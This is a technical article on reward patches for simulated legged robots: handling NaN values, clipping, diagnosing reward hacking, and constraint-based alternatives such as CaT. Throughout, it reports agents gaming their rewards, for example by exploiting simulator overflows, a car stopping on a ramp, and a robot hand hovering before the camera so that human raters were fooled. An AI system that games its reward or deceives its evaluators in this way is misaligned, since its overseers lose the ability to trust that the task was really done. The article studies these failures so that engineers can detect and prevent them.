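Zero is a safer replacement when no reward can be negative. Tassa and colleagues keep nearly all their rewards between 0 and 1, so a robot never gains by receiving 0. It may also lose nothing if it was already earning 0 by lying on the ground. The same holds for code that clips the total reward at zero.

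### Clipping, masking and the order of the code

Many people expect a clip to catch invalid values, but the usual functions let NaN through and turn infinities into ordinary-looking rewards.

| Code | NaN becomes | +∞ becomes | −∞ becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `torch.clamp(x, min=0)` | NaN | +∞ | 0 |
| `torch.clamp(x, min=-1, max=1)` | NaN | 1 | −1 |
| Python's `max(x, 0)` | NaN | +∞ | 0 |
| Python's `max(0, x)` | 0 | +∞ | 0 |
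| `torch.nan_to_num(x)` | 0 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | −3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| `nan_to_num`, then `clamp` to ±1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| `x * 0` | NaN | NaN | NaN |
| `torch.where(torch.isfinite(x), x, f)` | f | f | f |

If one argument is NaN, the result of Python's `max` depends on the order of the arguments, because `max` keeps the first value unless the second is larger, and greater-than comparisons with NaN are always false.

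A floor clip guards against minus infinity without raising an error. In the example of the doubling joint speed, the squared penalty overflows, the total becomes minus infinity, and the clip returns 0, the same reward the robot gets for any other bad step.

An upper cap causes more harm, because it turns plus infinity into the highest reward the code allows. Suppose the navigation code replaces NaN with 0 and then clips the progress reward to between 0 and 1. A robot that steps into a spot with no route gets 0 on the way in, 0 while it stays there and 1 on the way out, the same as for a metre of progress. It can collect this reward repeatedly. With limits of −1 and 1, the loss on the way in would roughly cancel the gain. It is better to handle "no route" before subtracting the two distances.

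Multiplying by zero doesn't remove an invalid value. Code often switches a term off with a mask, as in `forward_vel * is_moving`, but NaN times zero is still NaN. The time-out correction `rewards += gamma * values * time_outs` has the same problem, since a NaN in `values` makes the reward NaN even on steps without a time-out. `torch.where` avoids this by selecting one value or the other instead of multiplying.

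Replacing invalid values also hides the fault from later checks. `VecCheckNan` inspects rewards after the environment returns them, so it can't detect a NaN that the reward function has already turned into 0. The code should count invalid values before it replaces them.

### Discarding the sample

The last option is to leave the affected data out of training. If the code drops only the broken step, it has to cut the sequence there and bootstrap from the last valid state, because the returns for earlier steps still depend on an estimate of later rewards. The policy then learns nothing about the action that broke the simulation.

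Dropping the whole episode is worse because it changes which behaviour looks best. Suppose a violent leap across a gap earns 10 when it works but breaks the simulation four times in five, while a careful crossing always earns 6. Counting broken attempts as 0, the leap averages 2. If the code discards them, the leap averages 10, and training favours it. Discarding is reasonable for faults unrelated to the robot's behaviour, such as a corrupted file in a recorded dataset.

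### Evidence that agents exploit numerical errors

Tassa and colleagues warn that learning agents are very good at finding and exploiting instabilities. Before releasing their tasks, they ran several learning algorithms on each one and revised it until the physics was stable and they found no exploits. They also cite Karl Sims, who evolved virtual creatures in a physics simulator and observed in 1994 that evolution will inevitably find any bug that leaks energy, even a rounding error.

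*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of such cases. Some of Sims's swimming creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that the simulator's errors accumulated and pushed the creatures through the water. In a later project, the simulator used larger time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Creatures evolved to have only a few cells, so they sank slightly into the ground between steps and vibrated along as the simulator pushed them out. All the numbers in these cases seem to have stayed finite, so a NaN guard would not have caught them.

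In 1997 Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The program controlled the pressure on two drums attached to a cable that catches the aircraft, and it scored well if the forces on the aircraft and pilot stayed low. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The evolved programs produced a force so large that it overflowed the calculation and rolled over to zero, which earned a perfect score.

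IEEE floating-point numbers overflow to infinity instead of rolling over, so the same programs would produce an infinite force and, if the score subtracts the force, the worst possible score. A guard that replaces infinite forces with zero would make the exploit work again.

Reinforcement learning has also caused numerical errors in a simulator. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) automatically tuned the settings of an agent that learns a model of its surroundings and plans with it. One task was HalfCheetah, in which a flat, two-legged body has to run as fast as possible. Some tuned agents learned to cartwheel continuously, which was much faster than running, until the MuJoCo simulator failed with an overflow error. The best groups of agents reached returns of around 50,000 over 1,000 steps, about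 ten times what the hand-tuned settings achieved. Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe the same work in *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* and quote MuJoCo's warning of a "Nan, Inf or huge value" in the accelerations.

The cheetah was rewarded for speed. The overflow was a side effect, and the agents gained nothing from it because the runs stopped when the error occurred. One variant of the tuning method returned agents to an earlier checkpoint when their performance dropped, and its agents didn't discover the cartwheel. Zhang and colleagues explain that an agent has to stumble and fall before it can learn to roll, and this variant replaced agents that stumbled. It reliably produced fast runners instead, which scored around 10,000.

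Feldt's programs exploited an overflow, and Sims's creatures exploited finite errors, but neither exploited a guard against invalid values. Published cases of a robot learning to trigger a NaN guard for its replacement reward are hard to find. The risk is inferred from the facts that agents find numerical faults and that some guards reward them. A small influence over breaks is enough for the incentive to matter. If breaking the simulation gains the robot 50, and thrashing harder raises the chance of a break by one in a thousand per step, thrashing harder adds an expected 0.05 per step, a tenth of what the untrained robot in the example loses on an ordinary step. The robot can't exploit breaks that occur at random regardless of what it does.

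### A recommended guard

The guard below handles one robot. Like the guard in the last row of the table, it ends the episode and makes breaking the simulation slightly worse than continuing. V is the critic's estimate for the last valid observation, which is from before the step.

```
broken = not all_finite(positions, velocities)
broken = broken or max_joint_speed > SPEED_LIMIT
if broken: count["state"] += 1

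failed, timed_out = check_termination(state)

total = 0
for name in terms:
    r = terms[name](state) * weight[name] * dt
    if not isfinite(r):
        count[name] += 1
        broken = True
        r = 0                         # placeholder, replaced below
    total += r

total = clip_or_cap(total)
total += weight["termination"] * dt * failed

if broken:
    save_recent_states()              # first few cases only
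    if DEBUG: raise Error
    total = -MARGIN + gamma * V
    timed_out = False                 # V is already included

reset_needed = broken or failed or timed_out
```

The replacement comes last, so no clip or termination penalty can change it. In code that handles thousands of robots at once, each `if` that changes a value becomes a `torch.where`. If the training library normalises rewards later, the terms `-MARGIN + gamma * V` have to go in after that step, because V is in normalised units.

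`SPEED_LIMIT` should be far above any speed the motors can reach, for example 200 radians per second for a motor rated at 20. `MARGIN` should exceed what a robot loses on a bad but ordinary step. If the robot can't avoid breaking the simulation from some state, the critic's estimate for that state keeps dropping, as with the bootstrapped falls described earlier, so the critic's loss should be monitored here too. For a reward that is never negative, returning 0 and ending the episode without bootstrapping is simpler and usually good enough.

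The logs should include

- the number of broken episodes per million steps, separately for invalid states and for each reward term,
- the same number by terrain type and commanded speed,
- the average return of broken episodes and of all the others.

At one break per million steps, a 147-million-step run like the one Rudin and colleagues describe would have about 147 breaks, or one every ten iterations. A random simulator fault would produce a steady rate like this. If the rate climbs during training, the policy is moving towards states that break the simulator. The cause may be the replacement reward, or the task itself, as with the cartwheeling cheetah. The saved states and the returns of the broken episodes help to distinguish the two.

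The guard also needs a test. Stable-Baselines3 demonstrates its checker with a dummy environment that returns NaN in 1% of observations and infinity in another 1%. For reward code, setting one robot's joint speed to NaN by hand and running a single step is enough. That robot's reward should equal the intended replacement, the other robots' rewards should stay the same, the next observation should be finite, and the count should rise by one.

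## Checking whether a patch hides reward hacking

Engineers usually add a patch because a training curve looks wrong, and keep it if the curve improves. The improvement is weak evidence that the robot does the task, because the patch changes the reward being plotted. The review below starts with measurements that the patch can't directly alter and ends with training runs without it. This review matters most for patches that fail the invariance test.

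### Metrics and logs

This check needs task metrics that are chosen before anyone looks at the results and calculated from the simulator's true state, in code that the reward doesn't use. For a walking robot, they might be progress in the commanded direction, falls per kilometre, energy per metre and peak joint torque. The metrics have to distinguish useful movement from useless movement. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, and they point out that tracking how far agents moved doesn't show which way they went. Similarly, total path length gives a robot full credit for pacing back and forth.

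Task metrics catch behaviour that earns reward without doing the task, but they miss whatever nobody thought to measure. They also become less informative once someone tunes the reward to improve them, so at least one metric should not be used for tuning.

The next step is to log the raw reward beside the patched one, and to record what each patch did:

```
value = raw = sum(terms)
for patch in patches:
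    new = patch(value)
    acted[patch]  += (new != value)    # how often
    change[patch] += new - value       # how much
    value = new
log(raw, value, acted, change)
```

If the patched reward rises while the raw reward falls, the policy is probably exploiting a patch. If both rise, the raw reward may still be misspecified. Comparing the two rewards also misses patches outside the reward code, such as termination rules.

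Counts of how often a patch acts show whether it still handles exceptions or has become part of the objective. A cap that acts on one step in 100,000 is probably removing simulator glitches, while a floor clip that acts on most steps largely determines what the robot learns. However, a patch that rarely acts can still change the return a great deal, so frequency alone can mislead. The counts are far more useful when split by command, terrain and stage of training, and the NaN counts belong in the same log.

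The next step is to compare the task metrics with the reward. NVIDIA's rule is that an agent is reward hacking if the reward rises while the task metrics stagnate. The comparison has to be between different policies, such as checkpoints or separate training runs. Pan and colleagues found reward hacking even where the training reward and the true reward were clearly positively correlated across 30 test runs of one policy. This can happen because a policy's luckier runs may score higher on both rewards, even when switching to another policy raises the training reward and lowers the true reward.

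### Videos, seeds and retraining

Videos show behavior that no metric covers, such as a robot dragging a leg or sliding on its belly. They are most useful when chosen from the episodes with the highest reward and those with the largest gap between patched and raw reward, because a random sample may contain neither.

Watching videos of a trained policy can miss reward hacking, because videos don't show forces and people can misjudge speed. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a 2026 benchmark of systems in which language models write reward code, two authors watched clips of trained policies and rated whether the robot had completed the task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark's scores at 0.78 on robot-arm tasks, but only 0.26 on HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks. The paper suggests that forward speed is hard to judge when the gait is poor. The humanoid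 scores are themselves unreliable, as described below, so rater error may not explain all of the mismatch. In a simulated care task, a robot scratching a patient's arm scored well while pressing with more than 3,000 newtons at one point, enough to cause severe pain.

Dharna and colleagues describe a robot hand whose training reward came from people judging videos of it. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only seemed to be holding the object. A reviewer's opinion doesn't normally feed into training, but an engineer who keeps changing the reward until the videos look right is also selecting for appearance.

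Repeating the run with other random seeds catches exploits that appear in only some training runs. NVIDIA recommends at least five seeds for the final settings. If an exploit appears in one run in five, five seeds will miss it 33% of the time, and it takes 11 seeds to bring that below 10%. More seeds don't help with an exploit that appears only after longer training.

The last check, which takes the most compute, is to remove the patches one at a time and retrain. With six patches and five seeds, that is 35 runs including the baseline, or about 12 hours for runs as short as those of Rudin and colleagues. Training from scratch shows whether the robot needs the patch to learn, while continuing from the finished policy shows whether its final behaviour depends on the patch. Without a floor clip, an untrained robot may learn to fall at once, which is weak evidence about the finished gait. But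 if a finished walker becomes gentler and its raw reward climbs once the clip is gone, the clip had been hiding violent steps.

Removing patches one at a time can miss redundant ones. If a cap and a termination rule both block the same simulator glitch, removing only one changes nothing, so it's worth removing related patches together. Bad behaviour after a removal also doesn't prove that the patch was a mistake. When researchers removed a rule setting a minimum torso height, their humanoid began sliding along on its hips, which showed that the rule had been compensating for a missing reward term.

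### A worked diagnosis

The log below is invented. A four-legged robot trains on flat ground with the nine-term reward and a floor clip. Episodes last up to 20 seconds. In each episode, 40% of the robots have to stand still and 60% have to walk forward at 1 m/s, so a perfect policy would average 12 metres.

| Iteration (invented data) | Patched reward per episode | Net distance walked | Steps clipped at zero |
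|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3.1 | 0.9 m | 61% |
| 600 | 5.0 | 1.0 m | 60% |
| 900 | 6.8 | 0.9 m | 60% |
| 1,200 | 8.2 | 1.0 m | 60% |

The reward has more than doubled, but the robots walk no further. The clipped steps receive zero reward, so the whole increase comes from the other 40% of steps. At least five explanations are consistent with these results.

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
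| Robots told to stand have learned to; those told to walk are clipped on nearly every step | Clipped share near 0% in one group and near 100% in the other |
| Robots told to walk rock back and forth, earning reward on forward swings while the clip hides the rest | Clipped and unclipped steps alternate within an episode; raw reward flat or falling |
| Robots fall later, so they collect small rewards for longer | Episode length rises; reward per step stays flat |
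| Robots told to walk are moving more smoothly but haven't started walking yet | Their raw reward rises, although the clip hides most of the gain |
| Robots walk in curves, which net distance hides | Path length rises while net distance stays flat |

Replaying the saved checkpoints and logging the raw reward separately for each command distinguishes all five explanations without new training. For example, suppose the reward is clipped on 2% of steps for robots told to stand and on 99% for robots told to walk, which averages to 60%. If the raw reward for the robots told to walk has also stayed near −40 per episode, and every episode lasts the full 20 seconds, only the first explanation fits.

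No robot is earning a high reward through bad behaviour, even though this would count as reward hacking under NVIDIA's rule. The standing robots are doing what they should, and the others receive almost no signal to learn from.

The replay doesn't prove that the clip is the cause, because simulated motors that are too weak, for example, could also keep the robots from walking. A run with the penalties at a tenth of their weight tests this. If the clip is blocking learning, more totals will rise above zero and the robots should start to walk. Removing the clip is less informative, because the robots might learn to fall immediately, which would be a different failure.

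### Experiments with faulty rewards

Pan and colleagues deliberately built nine faulty rewards and tested them on increasingly capable agents. The agents controlled cars in traffic, set social-distancing rules in a simulated epidemic, dosed insulin or played the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers trained each agent on a faulty reward and scored it with the true one. They varied network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. Five of the nine faulty rewards led to policies with low true reward, and in four of those cases the true reward dropped suddenly at some network size.

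One of the sudden drops occurred in a task where the agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a highway. The true goal was a short average commute, but the training reward was the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This let the many cars on the highway keep their speed, which raised the average speed. The average commute also rose, because the stopped car's passengers were stuck. Tests on the smaller networks would not have revealed this behavior.

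Factors other than network size also mattered. When the agent could control a car's acceleration more finely, its training reward stayed about the same but its true reward fell. In Riverraid, when the penalty for jerky movement was too small, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Pan and colleagues list what appears to be the same reward as harmless in their comparison of network sizes, so a reward that passes a test of network size can still fail when training runs longer.

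The type of fault also seemed to matter. In the main comparison, only one of the four rewards with a wrong weight did harm, while three of the four that measured the wrong quantity did. The ninth reward, which measured speed on only part of the road, also did harm. Nine cases are too few to estimate rates, but patches that change what a reward measures probably deserve the closest scrutiny.

None of the tasks involves legs or contact with the ground, but they resemble locomotion in some ways. Two of the four used PPO, and some of the rewards combine a task term with a penalty for abrupt movement. Because the researchers chose faulty rewards, the figure of five out of nine can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary hand-tuned reward fails.

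They also tried to detect bad policies automatically by measuring how differently a new policy and a trusted one choose actions in the same situations. A reviewer could use the policy from before the patch as the trusted one. The best detector for each task rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one between 71% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, and nobody could know in advance which would work on a new task.

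### How people tune rewards

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied the tuning process in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. In their grid world, an agent has 200 steps and must avoid being hungry for as many of them as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the food and water are in different corners. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not hungry and thirsty or not thirsty.

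One study trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did the real task. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.07 (1 would mean the same order). The rankings for two different learning rates had a correlation of 0.11. A smaller test with 107 reward functions found a correlation of 0.25 between PPO and a related algorithm, A2C, and roughly zero for most other pairs. Reward weights tuned for one PPO configuration may therefore need retuning after a change that looks unrelated to the reward.

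The researchers then gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students, an hour to solve the task. Just over half (53%) submitted a reward function whose best policy was wrong for at least one placement of food and water. Most participants (83%) had judged how good each state was on its own, without working out what the rewards would add up to. One participant gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, which made it best to stay at the water and drink forever. The same problem occurs when a walking robot stands still to collect a survival bonus.

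Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants overfitted their reward to an algorithm or its settings. This figure needs some caution because the threshold was low. They counted a case as overfitting if an earlier attempt beat the final one by 20,000 non-hungry steps over 5,000 episodes with any one of three algorithms, an average of only 4 steps per 200-step episode. Some differences were much larger. For example, one participant's discarded reward scored 138,092 and their final one scored 1,031.

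The study covers only one task in a grid world without physics, so only the tuning process carries over to robots. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had used trial and error for their latest reward function. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once to help the algorithm learn.

### Testing a reward on imagined trajectories

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight sanity checks for reward functions in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, several of which need no training. One tests whether a reward function ranks two trajectories in the same order that people would without hesitation. When the researchers compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked, seven of nine published driving rewards gave the crash a higher total.

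Another check asks how much risk a reward accepts. If a trip succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in a crash, driving and staying parked are equally good when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}},$$

where G is the total reward. Solving for p gives the crash rate at which driving stops being worthwhile. None of the nine rewards required driving more safely than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The strictest would have accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes.

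These rewards came from research in simulators, one of them from a racing game, and the calculation ignores discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. A realistic crash penalty could also teach an agent early in training never to drive, as with the navigating robots that freeze. Knox and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value.

The driving rewards are hand-weighted sums much like those for robot navigation, so the checks transfer easily to navigation. For walking, the equivalent check compares a robot that walks for a few seconds and falls with one that stands still, as in the section on termination penalties.

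When a trained robot does something odd, Knox and colleagues suggest comparing the return of the recorded trajectory with that of a copy in which only the odd behaviour is edited out. If the edited copy scores lower, the reward probably encourages the behaviour. Running this test with and without each patch shows which patch is responsible. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) uses such comparisons to score how well a reward's ranking of behaviours matches a person's. The score is only as reliable as the person's stated preferences.

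*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* has the test closest to locomotion, which examined the rewards that HumanoidBench supplies for walking and crawling. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether this was just an artifact of training, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned comparable rewards. The study had only two raters, and an unnatural gait can still get a robot where it should go. The hand-written policies are stronger evidence, because a robot that rocks in place is neither walking nor crawling.

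### Hide-and-seek and repeated patching

In Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek game, the hiders receive a reward of 1 at each step when all of them are out of the seekers' sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers receive the opposite. Both teams can move boxes and ramps and lock them in place. According to Dharna and colleagues, early versions had no boundary, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The developers enclosed the arena and added a penalty of 10 for leaving an 18-metre square.

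After about 25 million episodes, the hiders then learned to build shelters. About 75 million episodes later, the seekers learned to climb in over ramps, and after another 10 million the hiders learned to lock the ramps away at the edge of the arena. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last strategy. But after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers began riding on top of boxes by exploiting the simulator flaw described in the section on noise. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built a shelter. In some runs they also exploited the arena's walls, which had stopped a different exploit, by pushing ramps out through them.

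A review at 200 million episodes would have found nothing wrong with the movement rules. OpenAI, where most of the researchers worked, wrote that agents "quite often" exploit an environment or its physics in unintended ways.

The developers patched the running away, but the hiders came up with the defence against box riding. The reward for hiding and seeking stayed the same throughout, and the later exploits came from the physics, so the case is not simply a series of failed patches. Dharna and colleagues report a second example from StarCraft, where agents rewarded for damage let their enemies' shields regenerate so that they could damage them again. After the developers fixed this, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

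### What a patch says about the objective

Many engineers treat patches as ordinary tuning and judge them by what the robot does. They can point to Rudin and colleagues' ANYmal, which climbed real stairs after the researchers had adjusted its reward weights by hand. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, and think trial and error probably caught any that had existed. Changing one threshold stopped the Pokémon agent from watching flowers, and four of Pan and colleagues' nine faulty rewards did no harm in the main comparison. On this view, demanding a perfect reward would stop useful work to prevent exploits that may never appear. But the evidence is biased, because researchers mostly publish the robots for which patching worked.

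Others treat each patch as a sign that the objective is wrong and may fail under stronger optimisation. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) reason that a designer checks a reward in certain training scenarios, so the reward is evidence of what the designer wants in those scenarios and may lead to bad behaviour on a new type of terrain. The sudden drops in Pan and colleagues' experiments and the late arrival of box riding show that good behaviour so far doesn't guarantee good behaviour later. Dharna and colleagues conclude that new objectives should remain untrusted even after extensive testing. But this view lacks a controlled experiment on walking robots in which a patched reward works at one level of optimisation and fails at a higher one. The argument also doesn't apply to every patch, since some only correct a simulator glitch or help an untrained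 robot start learning.

Testing a finished policy on the terrain where it will work is a reasonable way to approve it, because the policy no longer changes and can't discover new exploits. Reward code, however, gets reused with larger networks, longer training, faster control and other robots, and any of these changes can invalidate earlier test results. Approval of a patch should therefore name the training set-up used to test it, and a substantial change to that set-up is a reason to repeat the checks.

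## Replacing a patch with a better specification

A patch is usually worth replacing if it still acts on most steps after the robot has learned to walk well, or if its value needs retuning whenever someone changes the terrain, the commands or another weight. A second patch that exists only to repair the first is another bad sign. The simplest replacement is often to measure the right quantity, such as distance along open paths instead of in a straight line. Other cases need a larger change, such as stating limits as constraints, allowing for uncertainty about the reward, or having a program search for the reward code.

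### Limits instead of penalty weights

Constrained reinforcement learning separates the task from its limits. If J(π) is the expected return from the task and J_C(π) is an expected discounted cost, such as time spent above a torque limit, the problem is

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

The designer chooses the limit d. With an ordinary penalty, training maximises J − wJ_C, and the designer chooses the weight w.

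Suppose a fast gait earns a tracking reward of 1.0 per second and exceeds the torque limit 10% of the time, while a slow gait earns 0.8 and exceeds it 1% of the time. With a penalty weight of 3 on the share of time above the limit, the slow gait scores higher, 0.77 against 0.70. If the tracking weight is later doubled, the fast gait scores higher, 1.70 against 1.57, and the robot starts to overload its motors even though the torque penalty is unchanged. A constraint that caps the time above the torque limit at 2% rules out the fast gait under either tracking weight.

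Lagrangian methods adjust the weight w during training, raising it while the cost is above the limit d and lowering it while the cost is below. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) argue in *CaT* that constrained methods for walking robots tend to need extra critics and loss terms, and that Lagrangian methods are often unstable.

### Constraints as Terminations, step by step

Their alternative, Constraints as Terminations (CaT), adds a few lines to PPO. Each limit becomes a number c that is positive when the robot breaks the limit. The motors of Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, should not apply more than 3 newton-metres, so the torque limit for one joint is c = |τ| − 3. After each batch of experience, the code computes

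```
v     = max(c, 0)                             # size of the violation
v_max = k * v_max + (1 - k) * batch_max(v)    # running maximum
delta = max over limits of p_max * clip(v / v_max, 0, 1)

reward = reward * (1 - delta)
done   = delta                                # a fraction, not 0 or 1
```

The fractional `done` makes PPO treat the episode as if it had ended with probability δ, but the simulator doesn't reset the robot. A violation therefore scales down the reward for the current step and everything after it:

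$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big(\prod_{k=0}^{t}(1-\delta_k)\Big) r_t\Big].$$

If a joint applies 4 newton-metres, 1 over its limit, the recent maximum violation is 2 and p_max is 0.25, then δ = 0.25 × 1/2 = 0.125. A robot that earns 0.02 per step has a discounted future reward of 2 at γ = 0.99, so this one violation reduces its return by 0.25, or more than 12 steps of reward. Under a floor clip, the same violation could directly remove at most the 0.02 earned on that step. A robot that exceeds the limit by this much on every step has a return of 0.13. Doubling the tracking weight also doubles these losses, so it doesn't weaken the limit relative to tracking as it did with the fixed penalty.

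Chane-Sane and colleagues set p_max to 1 for hard constraints, which cover foot forces above 50 newtons and collisions of the knees or body. For the other constraints, p_max rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training so that the robot can explore early on. The robot has more than 60 constraints in total. Some only define a walking style, such as keeping the body level, and apply only on flat ground.

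Three details need care in review. Before any robot has broken a limit, `v_max` can be 0, so the divisor needs a small positive minimum to avoid NaN. A simulator glitch that raises `v_max` from 2 to 50 cuts δ in the example from 0.125 to 0.005 until the average recovers. The rewards must not be negative, because scaling down negative future rewards increases the return and would bring back the incentive to fall. Adding a constant to keep them positive also increases the reward lost with each violation.

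### Results on the robot and later work

In simulation on flat ground, averaged over four seeds, CaT earned a total reward of 683 and broke the torque limit 0.5% of the time. P3O, another constrained method, earned 593 and broke it 8% of the time. Two stricter versions of CaT, one that ended all future reward at any violation and one that made every limit hard, learned nothing because an untrained robot always breaks some limit and so never received a useful signal.

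Chane-Sane and colleagues then tested the real Solo-12 on stairs, a slope and a 24 cm platform almost as high as the robot. They ran 10 attempts per obstacle for each of four seeds.

| Version | Average success | Time above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity tracking as a reward | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| Velocity tracking as a constraint | 90.6% | 1.7% |
| Style limits active on all terrain | 34.4% | 3.7% |

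Most of the difference between the first two rows came from climbing stairs sideways, where success was 42.5% with the tracking reward and 85% with the tracking constraint. With the reward, the robot often stayed where it was. These tests support the method, but they relied on motion-capture cameras for the terrain map. They also didn't include a policy trained with ordinary hand-weighted penalties, so they don't show how much CaT improves on good tuning.

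*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) applies CaT to a simulated four-legged robot with an arm, walking under lunar gravity. On average, the policy brought the end of the arm to within 3.2 cm and 6.8 degrees of its target. It broke no hard limits and spent up to ten times less time breaking soft limits than a policy trained without constraints.

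A soft limit is only a strong preference, because a robot will still break it slightly when the extra reward outweighs the future reward it loses. Breaking several limits at once is penalized no more than breaking the worst one alone, since δ is a maximum. No setting specifies how often a robot may exceed a soft limit, so p_max still has to be tuned.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues warn that CaT weakens any penalties left in existing reward code, because it multiplies the whole reward by 1 − δ. A power penalty of 0.01 shrinks to 0.005 when δ is 0.5 and disappears when the robot breaks a hard limit, so the penalty weakens as the robot's violations get worse. They therefore write every such term as a bounded, non-negative reward, for instance one that is highest when power use is low.

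Other recent work uses constraints more sparingly or more flexibly. *LoComposition* (2026) uses them only for operational limits and shapes the gait with an energy term. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) allows different limits in training and deployment, so an engineer can adjust a limit on the deployed robot.

### The cleaning robot with a penalty for hiding dirt

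Osei, whose simulated cleaning robot hid dirt under a rug to satisfy a sensor, also tested a remedy. It assigns a penalty of 1 for each cell the robot covers and 1 for dirt it is still carrying when the episode ends. Training subtracts twice the total penalty from the reward.

| Final policy | Sensor reward | Dirt delivered (of 4) | Cells covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reward only | 23 | 0 | 2 |
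| With the cost | 23 | 2 | 0 |

Osei calls this constrained reinforcement learning, but the multiplier stays fixed at 2, so the constraint is an ordinary penalty. The second robot also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. Much of the improvement was due to these demonstrations, because in an earlier version, new data gradually overwrote them and the robot drifted back towards delivering nothing. All training used a single 5-by-5 layout.

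Over an episode, the rise in the sensor reward exactly equals the number of deliveries plus the total cost. For the second robot, the rise was 3, with 2 deliveries and a total cost of 1, so it ended the episode still carrying one piece of dirt, although the text describes its policy as free of abandonment. If training enforced a hard limit K on the total cost, which Osei didn't test, deliveries could never fall more than K below the rise in the sensor reward.

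The identity also suggests a simpler fix, which is to reward deliveries directly. Anyone who can measure the sensor reward and the cost can subtract one from the other to get the number of deliveries. Before penalising an exploit, it is worth checking whether the simulator state used to detect it could also be used to compute a correct reward.

### Treating the reward as evidence

A constraint helps only with a danger the designer has thought of. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' main example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and for preferring dirt paths to grass. The training maps contain no lava, so the reward has no term for it. On a new map, a robot that optimizes the reward as written drives straight through the lava.

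Inverse reward design treats the written weights $\tilde w$ as evidence about the true weights w*. It assumes that a designer tends to pick weights that produce good behaviour on the training map:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,]\big).$$

Here ξ is the path the robot takes on the training map when it follows $\tilde w$, φ(ξ) counts the features on that path, such as grass cells, and β is how much to trust the designer. Bayes' rule then gives a range of plausible true weights. If the training map has no lava, lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 all lead to the same path, so all three remain plausible. The robot plans for the worst plausible case. Crossing two lava cells could score −20, so the robot takes any detour that loses less than that.

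In grid worlds with 5% lava, this robot avoided the lava far better than the literal one, even when the designer had never defined a lava feature and the robot saw only raw sensor values. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. Inference was harder for inverse reward design because the labels are a non-linear function of the sensor values and the method looks for a linear reward.

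The robot also avoids beneficial things that the training maps didn't contain, such as a pot of gold. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. If staying put always scores zero, the robot stays put whenever some plausible set of weights gives moving a negative score, much like the navigators that freeze. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by comparing each plan with typical behaviour on the training map. The method assumes a reward that is linear in its features and has to solve many planning problems, which would take a lot of computation for a legged robot. Its reasoning is still useful for reviewing a reward function, because if a weight never affected behaviour in training, there is no evidence that it suits new terrain.

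### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes a method that needs no planning. The agent trains five value estimators and collects reward ratings from three annotators, then scores each action as

$$\text{score} = \frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(\alpha\sigma_m + \beta\sigma_h)},$$

where μ is the average estimated value, σ_m measures disagreement among the estimators and σ_h disagreement among the annotators. With the paper's settings, λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5, an action worth 8 with σ_m = 1 and σ_h = 2 scores only 2. A well-understood action worth 5 scores nearly 5 and wins.

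In a 10-by-10 grid with three traps that give a misleading reward of 4, the method cut trap visits by 93.6%, from 4,290 to 274 over the last 100 episodes. However, the mean reward was only 1.23, compared with 8.2 for reaching the goal by the shortest route, so the agent seems to have avoided the traps without often reaching the goal. In a smaller grid, the true return improved from −19.8 to −4.0 but was still negative.

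The test also made the traps easy to detect, because the annotators were programs and one of them gave erratic ratings specifically at the traps. The agent still visited a trap 4 times when it used estimator disagreement alone, compared with about 16 times with ordinary learning and almost never with the full method.

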